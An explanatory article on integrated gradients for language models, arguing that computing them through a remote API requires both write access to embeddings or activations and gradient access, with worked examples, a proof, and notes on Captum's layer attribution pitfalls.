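# Integrated gradients on language models: why an API must allow both writing and gradients

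## What are integrated gradients, and what do reading, writing and gradient access mean?

Integrated gradients is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It gives each part of the input an attribution, a score for how much that part contributed to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) and tried it on two image models, two text models and a chemistry model. Researchers now use it on large language models, for instance to find which words of a prompt made the model's answer more likely.

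Integrated gradients requires derivatives at a series of points between a neutral reference input and the real one. In a language model, those points are lists of numbers that don't correspond to any text. Someone with the model's weights on their own machine can feed in these numbers directly, but someone using an API (application programming interface, the set of requests that a provider's server accepts) can do so only if the provider supports it.

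### From a prompt to a single number

A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with its index in a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a vector for each index in a table it learned in training. That vector is the token's embedding, and in current models it is typically a few thousand numbers long.

In the forward pass, the embeddings go through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector at every token position, and these vectors are called activations. The model uses the last layer's activation to compute one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

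The backward pass starts from one number that the forward pass produced and works back through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to compute the derivative of that number with respect to every activation and every embedding. It is best known as a step in training, but attribution leaves the weights unchanged. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) switched off the derivatives for the weights, and on one example they measured 0.027 seconds for the backward pass and 0.069 seconds for the forward pass.

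The backward pass starts from a single number, called the scalar target, because differentiating a vector of d numbers in full would take d backward passes. The caller chooses the target, and this choice determines what the attribution explains. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that take both text and pictures, uses the logit of the model's top-ranked token. To explain why the model favoured one word over another, the caller can use the difference between their logits. Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, study models that fill in masked text over many passes, and use the summed log-probability of a whole completion.

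### Why one gradient is not enough

The obvious way to score an input is to take the gradient at that input. If a small change in some number would move the output a lot, the number presumably matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give a very small network for which this goes wrong:

$$F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. So F rises with slope 1 until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 (the reference input that stands for "nothing there") and an input of 2, F rises from 0 to 1. Since x is the only variable, it must account for the whole rise. Yet the gradient at x = 2 is 0, because F is flat there. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common refinement, also gives 0.

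This is usually called saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed an axiom, sensitivity, that rules it out. It requires that if the baseline and the input differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. Some earlier methods, including DeepLIFT, already avoided saturation by comparing the network's state at the baseline with its state at the input in one large step. But these methods can give different scores for two networks that compute exactly the same function, depending on how the networks are implemented. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a method that avoided both problems.

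### The formula

Their solution keeps the ordinary gradient and averages it over the whole way from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline and F is the scalar target. For a language model, x holds the embeddings of all the tokens in the prompt, and i indexes one number in one of those embeddings. As α goes from 0 to 1, x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The factor in front is how much number i changes along that line.

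In the saturating example, the line runs through the points 2α. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second half, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the correct attribution of 1.

No computer evaluates the integral exactly for a real network. In practice one takes m evenly spaced path points and averages the gradients there:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big)$$

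With m = 5 steps, the path points in the example are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradients at these points are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives an attribution of 0.8 instead of the correct 1. More steps reduce the error, and a strongly curved network needs more of them.

Integrated gradients corresponds to a rule that Aumann and Shapley published in 1974 for dividing the cost of a joint project among participants with different demands. In the same economics literature, Friedman (2004) proved that only path methods, which average gradients along some route from baseline to input, straight or not, always satisfy a certain short list of axioms. The argument for the straight path is symmetry. Two inputs that play interchangeable roles in the function and have equal values should get equal scores, and Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among single paths, only the straight one guarantees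 this.

### Completeness, and one score per token

The scores have a property that makes them easy to check. By the chain rule, the rate at which F changes along the line is the sum over i of (x_i − x′_i) times ∂F/∂x_i. Integrate both sides from α = 0 to α = 1 and the result is

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

This is completeness: exact attributions add up to the change in the scalar target between baseline and input.

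The *Integrated Gradients* page in the documentation for Captum, a widely used attribution library, has a two-variable example small enough to work by hand. The function is ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), the input is (3, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. On the straight line between them, the function stays at zero until the halfway point, and after that its gradient is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Each variable's attribution is its change multiplied by its average gradient along the line, so x₁ gets 3 × ½ = 1.5 and x₂ gets 1 × (−½) = −0.5. These sum to 1, the change in output, and x₂'s attribution is negative because increasing x₂ lowered the output.

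The approximate scores won't add up exactly to F(x) − F(x′), so the difference, called the completeness gap, serves as an error check. The size of the gap was 0.2 in the five-step calculation above. Captum's tutorial *IMDB TorchText Interpret* uses a small classifier of film reviews, which gives the sentence "It was a fantastic performance !" a positive rating of 0.96. The gap there is 0.0006 after 500 steps.

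Each score belongs to one number inside an embedding, so a ten-token prompt with embeddings of 4,000 numbers would produce 40,000 scores, too many to read easily. The usual remedy is to add up the scores within each token's embedding, signs included, which leaves one score per token. The total stays the same, so completeness still holds. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* then takes absolute values and divides by their total. This makes it easier to compare the text's share with the picture's, but the shares no longer add up to the change in the output.

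Completeness means that the attributions add up to the total change in the output, but it doesn't guarantee that they are divided correctly among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole change to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line from baseline to input. The Shapley-Shubik method, which switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over the orders, gives each input ½. Both methods satisfy completeness here, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective.

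Tests on language models have also given mixed results. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer a model while it runs, found integrated gradients more reliable than plain gradients or an average of gradients over noisy copies of the input. Liu and colleagues found less support for the method in six open models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. Integrated gradients performed best in only one of twelve combinations of model and dataset. Compared with the plain product of input and gradient, which takes one gradient at the real prompt, it did better in three combinations, equally well in two and worse in seven. They used 20 path points, the minimum that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, so approximation error may partly explain the weaker results. Still,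 the case for integrated gradients rests more on completeness and its handling of saturation than on evidence that it identifies important tokens better than other methods. Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes on attribution advise checking a high score by changing the token and seeing whether the output changes.

### Three kinds of access

An API can permit reading, writing and gradient access, and what a caller can compute depends on which of these it permits. NNsight, an open-source library for experiments on a model's internals, has short examples of all three. Its companion service, NDIF, runs such experiments on shared machines that host open-weight models, so a remote server can carry out these requests.

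**Read access** means the API returns the model's internal values. An example on the library's page at PyPI, the public index of Python packages, runs the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and returns the last layer's output at the last token. This output is one activation, given as a plain list of numbers.

**Write access** means the caller can supply embeddings directly or overwrite activations during a forward pass. The model then computes everything downstream from the new values. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) run Llama-3.1-8B on "The truth is the" and set three neurons in layer 16 to 10 at the last token. With this change, the model continues with a word like "lie" instead of "truth".

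**Gradient access** means that the API runs a backward pass and returns the derivative of a scalar target with respect to embeddings or activations. In another example on PyPI, the caller runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", starts the backward pass from the sum of all the logits, and requests the gradient at the last layer's output. The API returns one derivative for each number in that output. The sum of all the logits is just a convenient target for a demonstration, and for an attribution the caller would name a particular logit. The example request overwrites nothing, and an API that returns gradients only for requests like this offers read-only gradient access.

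With these definitions one can go through the formula term by term.

| Term | On a language model | Access it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| x | embeddings of the real prompt | read |
| x′ | embeddings of the baseline | read if the baseline consists of tokens; none if the caller makes it up, for example from zeros |
| x′ + α(x − x′) | a path point | write |
| ∂F/∂x_i at that point | derivative of the scalar target | gradient, in the same run as the write |
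| F(x) and F(x′) | the target at both ends, for the completeness gap | read; also write if the baseline consists of no tokens |

The subtraction, averaging and final multiplication are ordinary arithmetic that the caller can do locally. The fourth row is more demanding because the server must both accept a vector from the caller and differentiate at that vector.

Sundararajan and colleagues describe a method that needs no change to the network, only "a few calls to the standard gradient operator". For an image model, that more or less holds even for someone who controls only its input, since a photograph at 40 per cent brightness is still a photograph. With text, according to Captum's tutorial, one can't scale or subtract token indices (half of token 4,000 is not token 2,000 in any useful sense), so the interpolation has to happen after the embedding lookup, beyond the point where an ordinary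 prompt enters.

The usual terms for access to AI systems tend to blur the difference between reading, writing and gradient access. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access (send inputs, see outputs), grey-box access (limited information from inside, such as embeddings and activations) and white-box access (everything, including weights and gradients). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) keeps the same three levels. Neither paper's definitions list write access separately. Casper and colleagues also describe a "de facto white-box" arrangement, in which outsiders can run any process they like on the model but can't copy its parameters. This would allow reading, writing and taking gradients. An agreement that promises only "activations and gradients" doesn't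 specify whether the outsider may choose the vectors at which the server takes those gradients.

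## Why can read-only gradients not compute integrated gradients?

Suppose a provider returns gradients, but only for prompts that callers send as text. Callers may choose the prompt and the scalar target and repeat the request as often as they like. Even so, they cannot in general infer the gradients at the path points from the results. A function of two variables is enough to prove this.

### Path points are not prompts

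If the prompt is "The capital of France is", the baseline is "The capital of Italy is", and each country's name is a single token, then the path runs in a straight line from the embedding of "Italy" to the embedding of "France". Its midpoint is the average of the two embeddings. An ordinary prompt could reach this point only if some third token had exactly that average as its embedding. But a vocabulary of, for example, 100,000 tokens is 100,000 isolated points in a space of several thousand dimensions, and nothing in training places one of them on this line. If the prompts differ at several positions, each of those positions would need such a token at the same value of α.

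So read-only access provides gradients at most at the two ends of the path, unless the method deliberately routes the path through real words. If the caller made up the baseline, for example from zeros, read-only access provides gradients only at the input end.

The France and Italy pair needs no gradients. By completeness, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), and since only one token differs, its score is the whole change, which two forward passes are enough to compute. Gradients are needed when two or more tokens differ, because the change then has to be divided between them.

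### Two functions that agree on every prompt

Shrink the language model to two token positions, with embeddings that are one number long and a vocabulary of two tokens whose embeddings are 0 and 1. There are now only four prompts: (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Compare two possible models on them:

$$F_A = e_1 + e_2$$

$$F_B = e_1 + e_2 + \frac{2}{\pi}\sin^2(\pi e_1)\,\sin(2\pi e_2)$$

The extra term in F_B is zero whenever e₁ is 0 or 1, so both functions have the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 at the four prompts. The derivatives of F_B are

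$$\frac{\partial F_B}{\partial e_1} = 1 + 2\sin(2\pi e_1)\sin(2\pi e_2), \qquad \frac{\partial F_B}{\partial e_2} = 1 + 4\sin^2(\pi e_1)\cos(2\pi e_2)$$

At each of the four prompts the sines are zero, which leaves a gradient of (1, 1). F_A has that same gradient everywhere.

Now take (0,0) as the baseline and (1,1) as the input. On the straight path both embeddings equal α. For F_A the gradient never changes, so the attributions are (1, 1). For F_B they are

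$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 \big(1 + 2\sin^2(2\pi\alpha)\big)\,d\alpha = 1 + 1 = 2$$

$$\mathrm{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 \big(1 + 4\sin^2(\pi\alpha)\cos(2\pi\alpha)\big)\,d\alpha = 1 - 1 = 0$$

(The second integral uses the identity sin²(πα) = (1 − cos 2πα)/2. Over the path, cos 2πα averages 0 and cos² 2πα averages ½.) Both pairs of attributions sum to 2, as completeness requires, but the change is split equally between the two tokens for F_A and attributed entirely to the first token for F_B.

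A server running F_A and a server running F_B return the same answer to every read-only request, so any procedure that relies on those answers computes the same attributions for both models. The correct attributions differ, so the procedure is wrong for at least one of them. The best compromise, (1.5, 0.5), is off by half a unit on each token for both models. Sending more requests doesn't help, because there are only four possible requests.

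Second derivatives wouldn't distinguish the two functions either, since all of them are zero at the four prompts for both. Third derivatives differ, but raising the first sine to a higher even power would make those match too. The argument also doesn't depend on the tiny vocabulary. A real model accepts a finite number of prompts up to its maximum length, so one can always add a term whose value and gradient are zero at every prompt but which changes the gradient somewhere on the path.

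A caller with write access can avoid this problem by sending the midpoints of four equal intervals, α = 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. The derivative of F_B with respect to e₁ is 2 at all four points. The derivative with respect to e₂ is √2, −√2, −√2 and √2, which average to 0. The result is (2, 0), which is exactly correct.

Two midpoints, at α = 1/4 and 3/4, are too few. The gradient at both is (3, 1), so the attributions are also (3, 1), which sum to 4 instead of 2. This completeness gap of 2 shows that more steps are needed. A read-only caller who averages the gradients at the two ends gets (1, 1), which sums to 2, so the completeness check doesn't reveal that the split is wrong.

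| Calculation on F_B | Access | Attributions | Sum (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input only | read-only gradient | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Average of the two end gradients | read-only gradient | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Two midpoints | write and gradient | (3, 1) | 4 |
| Four midpoints | write and gradient | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Exact integral | – | (2, 0) | 2 |

Someone who cares only about behaviour on real prompts may well prefer (1, 1) to (2, 0) as an explanation of F_B, because on any text a user could type, F_B adds its two tokens, and changing either one from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. They can get (1, 1) without gradients from the Shapley-Shubik method, which switches tokens from baseline to input one at a time. As Sundararajan and colleagues note, this produces only combinations of baseline and input, and if the baseline consists of tokens, every such combination is a prompt. Each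 ordering of n tokens takes n forward passes, and there are n! orderings, so in practice one samples a few. Sundararajan and colleagues also suspect that some of these combinations look unlike anything in the training data and distort the scores, since half-replaced sentences are often nonsense. Shapley-Shubik is a reasonable alternative, but it is a different method, and the proof concerns only whether a read-only caller can compute integrated gradients.

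### What read-only gradients do give

A read-only caller can still take the gradient at the real prompt and multiply it by each token's displacement from the baseline:

$$(x_t - x'_t)\cdot\nabla_t F(x)$$

Here x_t is the whole embedding of token t, and the dot is a dot product. With a baseline of zeros, this is gradient times input. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes the gradient at the input as the coefficients of a first-order approximation to the model, which treats the slope as constant from the input back to the baseline. If the model were linear between the two, the result would equal integrated gradients.

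The same formula works on activations inside the model, where researchers call it attribution patching. It approximates activation patching, which runs the model on a prompt, overwrites one component's activation with its value from a contrasting prompt, and measures how the scalar target changes. A component might be an attention head, which moves information between token positions. Activation patching needs write access and a separate forward pass for each component. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* proposed estimating the effect from a gradient instead. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) scores all the connections in a model this way with two forward passes and one backward pass, without overwriting anything. A caller without write access can therefore estimate the results of thousands of patching experiments they can't run.

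The estimates vary a lot in accuracy. Syed and colleagues compared them with real activation patching on a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The relationship was fairly weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were on average about twice as large as the measured effects. When they gradually moved one badly misjudged activation from its original value to its replacement, the output curve flattened out, so extrapolating from its initial slope overestimated the effect. The estimate also fails completely wherever the gradient is zero. For example, the target may be the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched output distribution is from the original. This divergence is at its minimum of zero on the original prompt, so its gradient is zero for every component.

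Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error on fourteen combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five most important components, the error ranged from 7 to 69 per cent of the spread of true effects. They trace most of it to the curvature of the network downstream of the component. The curvature of the component's own activation function had almost no correlation with the error, so a caller can't predict the error from the component alone. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, had earlier identified two classes of failure, including cancellation, where opposing effects offset each other in the gradient.

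*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tests models that turn images and an instruction into robot movements. For one of them, π0.5, the effects estimated by attribution patching had a correlation of 0.089 with those measured by activation patching, which is not distinguishable from zero. Directional perturbations had the largest positive estimated effect of any kind of perturbation, but their measured effect was negative.

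Zhang and Wang also propose a correction that needs no write access. It adds half the second derivative along the displacement, taken at the unmodified activation. This term would be zero for F_B. To compute it, the server would have to differentiate through its own backward pass, which is more than returning a gradient. The correction reduced the error for Llama-3.1-8B from 19.8 to 8.4 per cent on a task where the model must work out which of two named people receives something. For the smaller Pythia-410M, the error on the same task rose from 22.3 to 47.5 per cent, because the displacement was too large for a second-order approximation. To fix this, they split the displacement into several steps and differentiate at each intermediate activation, which requires write access.

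If the baseline is a real prompt, the caller can take gradients at both ends and average them:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(x_t - x'_t)\cdot\big(\nabla_t F(x) + \nabla_t F(x')\big)$$

This is the trapezoid rule with a single interval. It gives the exact integral if the gradient changes at a constant rate along the path. It can also be right by luck. For the saturating function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the slopes are 1 at the baseline and 0 at the input, and the rule gives the correct attribution of 1. If the input moves from 2 to 4, the rule gives 2 although the output still rises by only 1, an error that the completeness check does catch.

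Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, tested the endpoint average on six tasks with GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. They scored the connections between the model's components and used the scores to pick out a circuit, a small subnetwork that should reproduce the model's behaviour when they corrupt everything outside it. Integrated gradients with five path points found more faithful circuits than the endpoint average on only one task, subject-verb agreement. This is encouraging for a read-only caller, but it doesn't show that the endpoint average is close to the integral. Finding a good circuit only requires ranking the important connections near the top, and Hanna and colleagues report that even their integrated gradients scores approximate real patching effects poorly. Their paired prompts also differ very little, for example "keys" against "key", so the path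 between them is probably short. Comparing a long prompt with a blank baseline is harder, and if the blank is a vector of zeros, a read-only caller can't compute the endpoint average at all.

Nor should one assume that a method with one backward pass gives a slightly noisier version of the same ranking. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared the scores from integrated gradients with those from relevance patching, which takes a single backward pass at the real prompt. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.36 on average. The number of path points can't be the whole explanation, because relevance patching also replaces the ordinary gradient with a different rule for passing scores back through the layers. (An API that returns only ordinary gradients couldn't run it either.)

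Even limited write access improves the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, start from the one-pass estimates and then overwrite 256 activations per layer to measure their effects exactly. Many of the errors on a given prompt have the same sign, so they take the median error in a sample of the measured components and shift all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. The gradients still come from an ordinary prompt, and the method overwrites activations only in forward passes.

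### How far the argument reaches

F_B was constructed rather than trained, and its extra term was added only to defeat a read-only caller. The proof therefore shows that read-only gradients can't guarantee an accurate result, but not how large the error usually is on a real language model. The measurements above suggest that the error depends heavily on the model and the task, ranging from a few per cent to large enough to make the scores useless. A caller with a token baseline can at least compute the completeness gap and discard any scores for which it is large.

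The example may still be less far-fetched than it looks. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves a related result for classifiers. For any classifier, there is another with the same outputs on all the data whose gradient explanations its builder can choose almost entirely. In the paper's example, a bank scores loan applicants mainly by gender, with a weight of 0.9 against 0.1 for income. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. The quantity 0.4 × income − taxes is then zero for every applicant, so the bank can add a thousand times that quantity to the score without changing any decision. This makes the gradient so much larger for income and taxes than for gender that gender hardly shows in the explanation.

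Such a bank cheats on purpose, and its trick changes the gradients at the data points, whereas F_B leaves those gradients unchanged. But according to Anders and colleagues, the trick works because training determines a classifier only in the directions along which the data vary. A language model likewise processes only real tokens during training, so the loss never directly measures what the model does halfway between two embeddings. The model is probably fairly smooth there, and the usefulness of first-order estimates on some tasks fits with that, but nothing guarantees it.

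The proof also assumes that the caller knows nothing about the model except the server's answers. Anyone who has the weights can evaluate the gradient at any point, so for open-weight models a read-only API is only an inconvenience. Callers of closed models usually don't get even read-only gradients. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that proprietary APIs give no access to gradients. It says the general alternative is to change the input and watch the output, but calls the cost of doing this prohibitive for generated text.

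### Writing without gradients

A server with the opposite restriction accepts any embeddings the caller sends and returns the scalar target, but never runs a backward pass. The caller can still compute integrated gradients by measuring slopes from the returned values instead of requesting gradients.

What makes this feasible is that one rarely needs a separate derivative for every number in an embedding. A token's score is the sum over its embedding, and at each path point that sum is the slope of F along one direction, the token's displacement d_t = x_t − x′_t. To estimate it, the caller runs the model at the path point p, moves token t's vector a small fraction h of its displacement further, and runs the model again:

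$$d_t\cdot\nabla_t F(p) \approx \frac{F(p + h\,d_t) - F(p)}{h}$$

Here p + h d_t means that only the vector at position t changes. Averaging this over the m path points gives the token's attribution. On F_B, four midpoints with three runs each recover (2, 0) up to a small error.

Each of the m path points needs one run at the point itself, shared by all n tokens, plus one run for each token, for a total of (n + 1)m forward passes. For a prompt of 200 tokens and 50 path points, that is 201 × 50 = 10,050 forward passes. With gradient access, 50 forward and 50 backward passes are enough, because one backward pass returns the derivatives for all tokens together. At the speeds that Liu and colleagues measured in their example, running the passes one after another would take about 5 seconds with gradient access and about 12 minutes without it. Scoring each number inside the embeddings would be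 impractical without gradients, because at 4,000 numbers per token it would take about 40 million forward passes.

Tokens that are the same in the input and the baseline have no displacement, so the caller can skip them. If only two tokens differ, three forward passes per path point are enough, or 150 passes for 50 path points, which takes little compute. The method needs far more compute in the common case of a long prompt and a blank baseline, because every token differs.

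A variant moves the tokens one at a time from each path point to the next and gives each token the resulting change in output. This takes nm + 1 forward passes, 10,001 in the example, and approaches integrated gradients as m grows. Its scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), because each change is measured from the previous output. The completeness gap is therefore zero for any m, so the caller loses the usual way of noticing that m is too small.

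Rounding can make the estimated slope badly wrong. Servers often run language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps about two to three significant decimal digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart. Suppose the target is a logit near 20, the true slope for some token is 0.5, and the caller chooses a step size of h = 0.01. The logit should change by 0.005, but both runs usually round to the same number, so the estimated slope is 0. Occasionally they round to neighbouring numbers, and the estimate is 0.125 / 0.01 = 12.5.

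A larger h makes the change easier to see, but it measures the slope over a longer stretch and so blurs the curvature that integrated gradients is meant to follow. If ε is the largest rounding error in one output and M the size of the second derivative along the displacement, the error in the slope is at most about

$$\frac{hM}{2} + \frac{2\varepsilon}{h}$$

This bound is smallest at h = 2√(ε/M), where it equals 2√(εM). In the example, ε is 0.0625, half the distance between neighbouring numbers. With M = 1, the best choice is h = 0.5, and the error can then be 0.5, as large as the slope. In 32-bit arithmetic, the same formula gives an error of about 0.002. Averaging over many path points removes some of the rounding error if it is random, but rounding inside the layers adds more. A backward pass also rounds its numbers, but low precision affects it much less because it never subtracts two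 nearly equal outputs and divides the difference by a small number.

A provider that offers writing without gradients would therefore also need to compute the target at high precision and return it with enough digits. Integrated gradients would then be practical for short prompts, or for pairs that differ in a few tokens. Gradient access makes the method practical for long prompts. Write access is necessary at any prompt length once two or more tokens differ, because no number of read-only requests can distinguish F_A from F_B.

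## What must be overwritten to attribute to a layer inside the model?

Layer integrated gradients applies the formula to a layer's activations instead of the embeddings, so it shows which parts of the model contributed to an output, such as which neurons in layer 10. The path runs from the layer's activations on the baseline to its activations on the real input. The caller has to overwrite these activations in the middle of a forward pass, so sending embeddings is not enough.

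### The calls that Captum makes

Captum implements the method, and one can read off from its source code what an API would have to allow. Let a be the layer's output on the input x, and a′ its output on the baseline x′. The steps are, in order:

1. Run the model on x and read a.
2. Run the model on x′ and read a′.
3. Compute the path points aₖ = a′ + αₖ(a − a′). The caller can do this locally.
4. For each path point, run the model on x again, replace the layer's output with aₖ, start a backward pass from the scalar target, and return the derivative with respect to aₖ.
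5. Average the derivatives and multiply by a − a′, again locally.
6. For the error check, run the model on x and on x′ and read the scalar target.

As a formula, with F(x | a ← aₖ) for the target when the model runs on x and the layer's output is aₖ:

$$\mathrm{LayerIG}_i \approx (a_i - a'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F(x \mid a \leftarrow a_k)}{\partial a_i}$$

(By default Captum takes 50 path points and uses Gauss-Legendre quadrature, which spaces the points unevenly and gives them different weights. The formula shows the plain average.)

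The replacement in step 4 uses a forward hook, a function that PyTorch, the library Captum is built on, calls whenever a chosen layer finishes. If the hook returns a value, PyTorch uses that value in place of the layer's output. Captum's hook returns the path point regardless of what the layer computed. Callers who want to attribute to a layer's input can choose a hook that runs before the layer and replaces its input.

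The model runs on the original input x at every path point, even at points close to a′. The baseline x′ is used only to produce a′ in step 2. This causes a problem with the error check, described below.

Step 4 must compute the derivative with respect to the vector that the caller sent. Once the hook has replaced the layer's own output, that output no longer affects the target, so the target's derivative with respect to it is zero. An API that lets callers overwrite a layer could easily return gradients for the discarded output by mistake. The write and the backward pass should also happen in one request, unless the server keeps the whole computation in memory between requests.

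### The residual stream keeps its original value

Li and Subramani describe a transformer as having a shared channel, called the residual stream, which starts out as the token embeddings. Each attention head and each MLP (a small feed-forward network that processes each token position separately) reads the stream and adds its output to it. The output of an attention layer or an MLP is therefore only part of the next layer's input.

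Overwriting one such output therefore changes only one term in a sum. The rest of the stream still has the values it gets from the real input. A very small model can show the consequence. Its stream starts at a single number x. Block 1 outputs twice what it reads, and block 2 outputs three times what it reads. The scalar target F is the final value of the stream.

With x = 1, block 1 adds 2 and the stream becomes 3. Block 2 then adds 9, so F is 12. With a baseline of 0, every value is 0.

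To attribute to block 1, the hook replaces block 1's output of 2 with 2α. The stream after block 1 is then 1 + 2α, because x is still 1, and F is 4(1 + 2α). The derivative with respect to block 1's output is 4 at every point on the path, so the score is 2 × 4 = 8. This is 4 less than F(x) − F(x′), which is 12. The difference is the embedding's contribution that bypasses block 1, partly straight to the output and partly through block 2.

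The scores do satisfy a form of completeness. They sum to the effect of the overwrite:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{LayerIG}_i = F(x) - F(x \mid a \leftarrow a')$$

In the example, F is 4 when the caller sets block 1's output to 0 and leaves x at 1, and 12 − 4 is 8.

Captum instead compares the sum of the scores with the difference between the model's outputs on the original input and the original baseline. Its documentation states that the two must be equal, and its code passes the original input and baseline to the function that computes the completeness gap (which Captum calls the convergence delta). For block 1, the gap would be 4. Because the example is linear, a single path point gives the exact integral, so the gap can't come from too few steps. Someone who mistook such a gap for approximation error on a real model could keep adding path points without ever removing it.

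The comparison is valid when everything the output depends on passes through the overwritten tensor. This is true of the embedding layer if the input and the baseline have the same length and positions. It is also true of the whole residual stream between two blocks. In the example, overwriting the stream after block 1 with 3α gives F = 12α and a score of 12. But the caller has to overwrite the stream at all token positions, because later attention layers can read the original values from any position that isn't overwritten.

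Callers therefore need to know what a server returns as a layer's output. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, for example, a decoder layer usually returns the updated residual stream, while the attention and MLP modules inside it return only what they add to the stream. For an attention or MLP module, the correct check takes one extra forward pass on x with the module's output set to a′, which requires write access but no gradient.

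### Why attributed layers may not feed one another

Captum accepts a list of layers and can overwrite all of them in the same run. According to its documentation, no layer in the list may produce the input of another. If layer 1 feeds layer 2 and layer 2 feeds layer 3, a caller who picks layer 2 can't also pick layer 1 or layer 3.

The reason is that each hook returns its path point whatever comes in. If the caller overwrites layers 1 and 2 together, the hook on layer 2 throws away everything that came from layer 1. Layer 1's path point then has no effect on the target, and its gradient is zero however important the layer is. (By default PyTorch stops with an error here.)

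A residual stream makes the mistake harder to notice. If the caller overwrites both blocks of the small model in the same run, no gradient is zero and no error appears. F becomes 1 + 2α + 9α, and the scores are 2 for block 1 and 9 for block 2. Block 1 scores 8 when it is overwritten alone, but 6 of that reaches the output through block 2, and the second hook cuts that route.

Captum doesn't check this condition. If the list has more than one layer, it only prints a warning that no layer should be "solely dependent" on another's output. Two transformer blocks would satisfy that wording, since the second also reads the embeddings and every other earlier output. The stricter rule in the documentation is the one to follow.

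| What the caller overwrites | Score | F at the start of the path | F(x) minus that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Output of block 1 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Whole stream after block 1 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Output of block 2 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Outputs of both blocks together | 2 and 9 | 1 | 11 |

Scoring each block in a separate run captures its full effect, but the scores can't be added up. The scores of 8 and 9 sum to 17, more than the total change of 12, because both include the 6 that passes through both blocks. Components that compute in parallel, such as the heads of one attention layer, don't have this problem, so a caller can overwrite them together.

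### Moving the embeddings and reading gradients inside

Finding a circuit requires a score for every component, and often for every connection between components. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections. The scoring methods differ mainly in which part of the model they overwrite.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed and colleagues used to score connections, overwrites nothing. For the connection from component u to a later component v, the score is

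$$\mathrm{EAP}(u,v) = (a_u - a'_u)\cdot\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial\,\mathrm{in}_v}$$

Here a_u and a′_u are the outputs of u on the real prompt and on a corrupted prompt, which serves as the baseline, and in_v is the input of v. The caller reads the outputs of all components on both prompts, plus the gradient at every component's input on the real prompt. The products for all pairs are local arithmetic. (Hanna and colleagues write the formula with a loss equal to −F and the difference reversed, which gives the same score.)

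To this Hanna and colleagues added integrated gradients, and called the result EAP-IG:

$$\mathrm{EAP\text{-}IG}(u,v) = (a_u - a'_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\big)}{\partial\,\mathrm{in}_v}$$

The vectors e and e′ are the embeddings of the two whole prompts. At each of the m path points, the caller writes only a blend of e and e′, and the model computes everything after it. The server then returns the gradient at every component's input. Because no hook blocks a path inside the model, one set of runs scores all the components, even when some feed into others.

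Blending also makes the KL divergence usable as a scalar target, because its gradient is zero at the real prompt but generally nonzero at a blended input.

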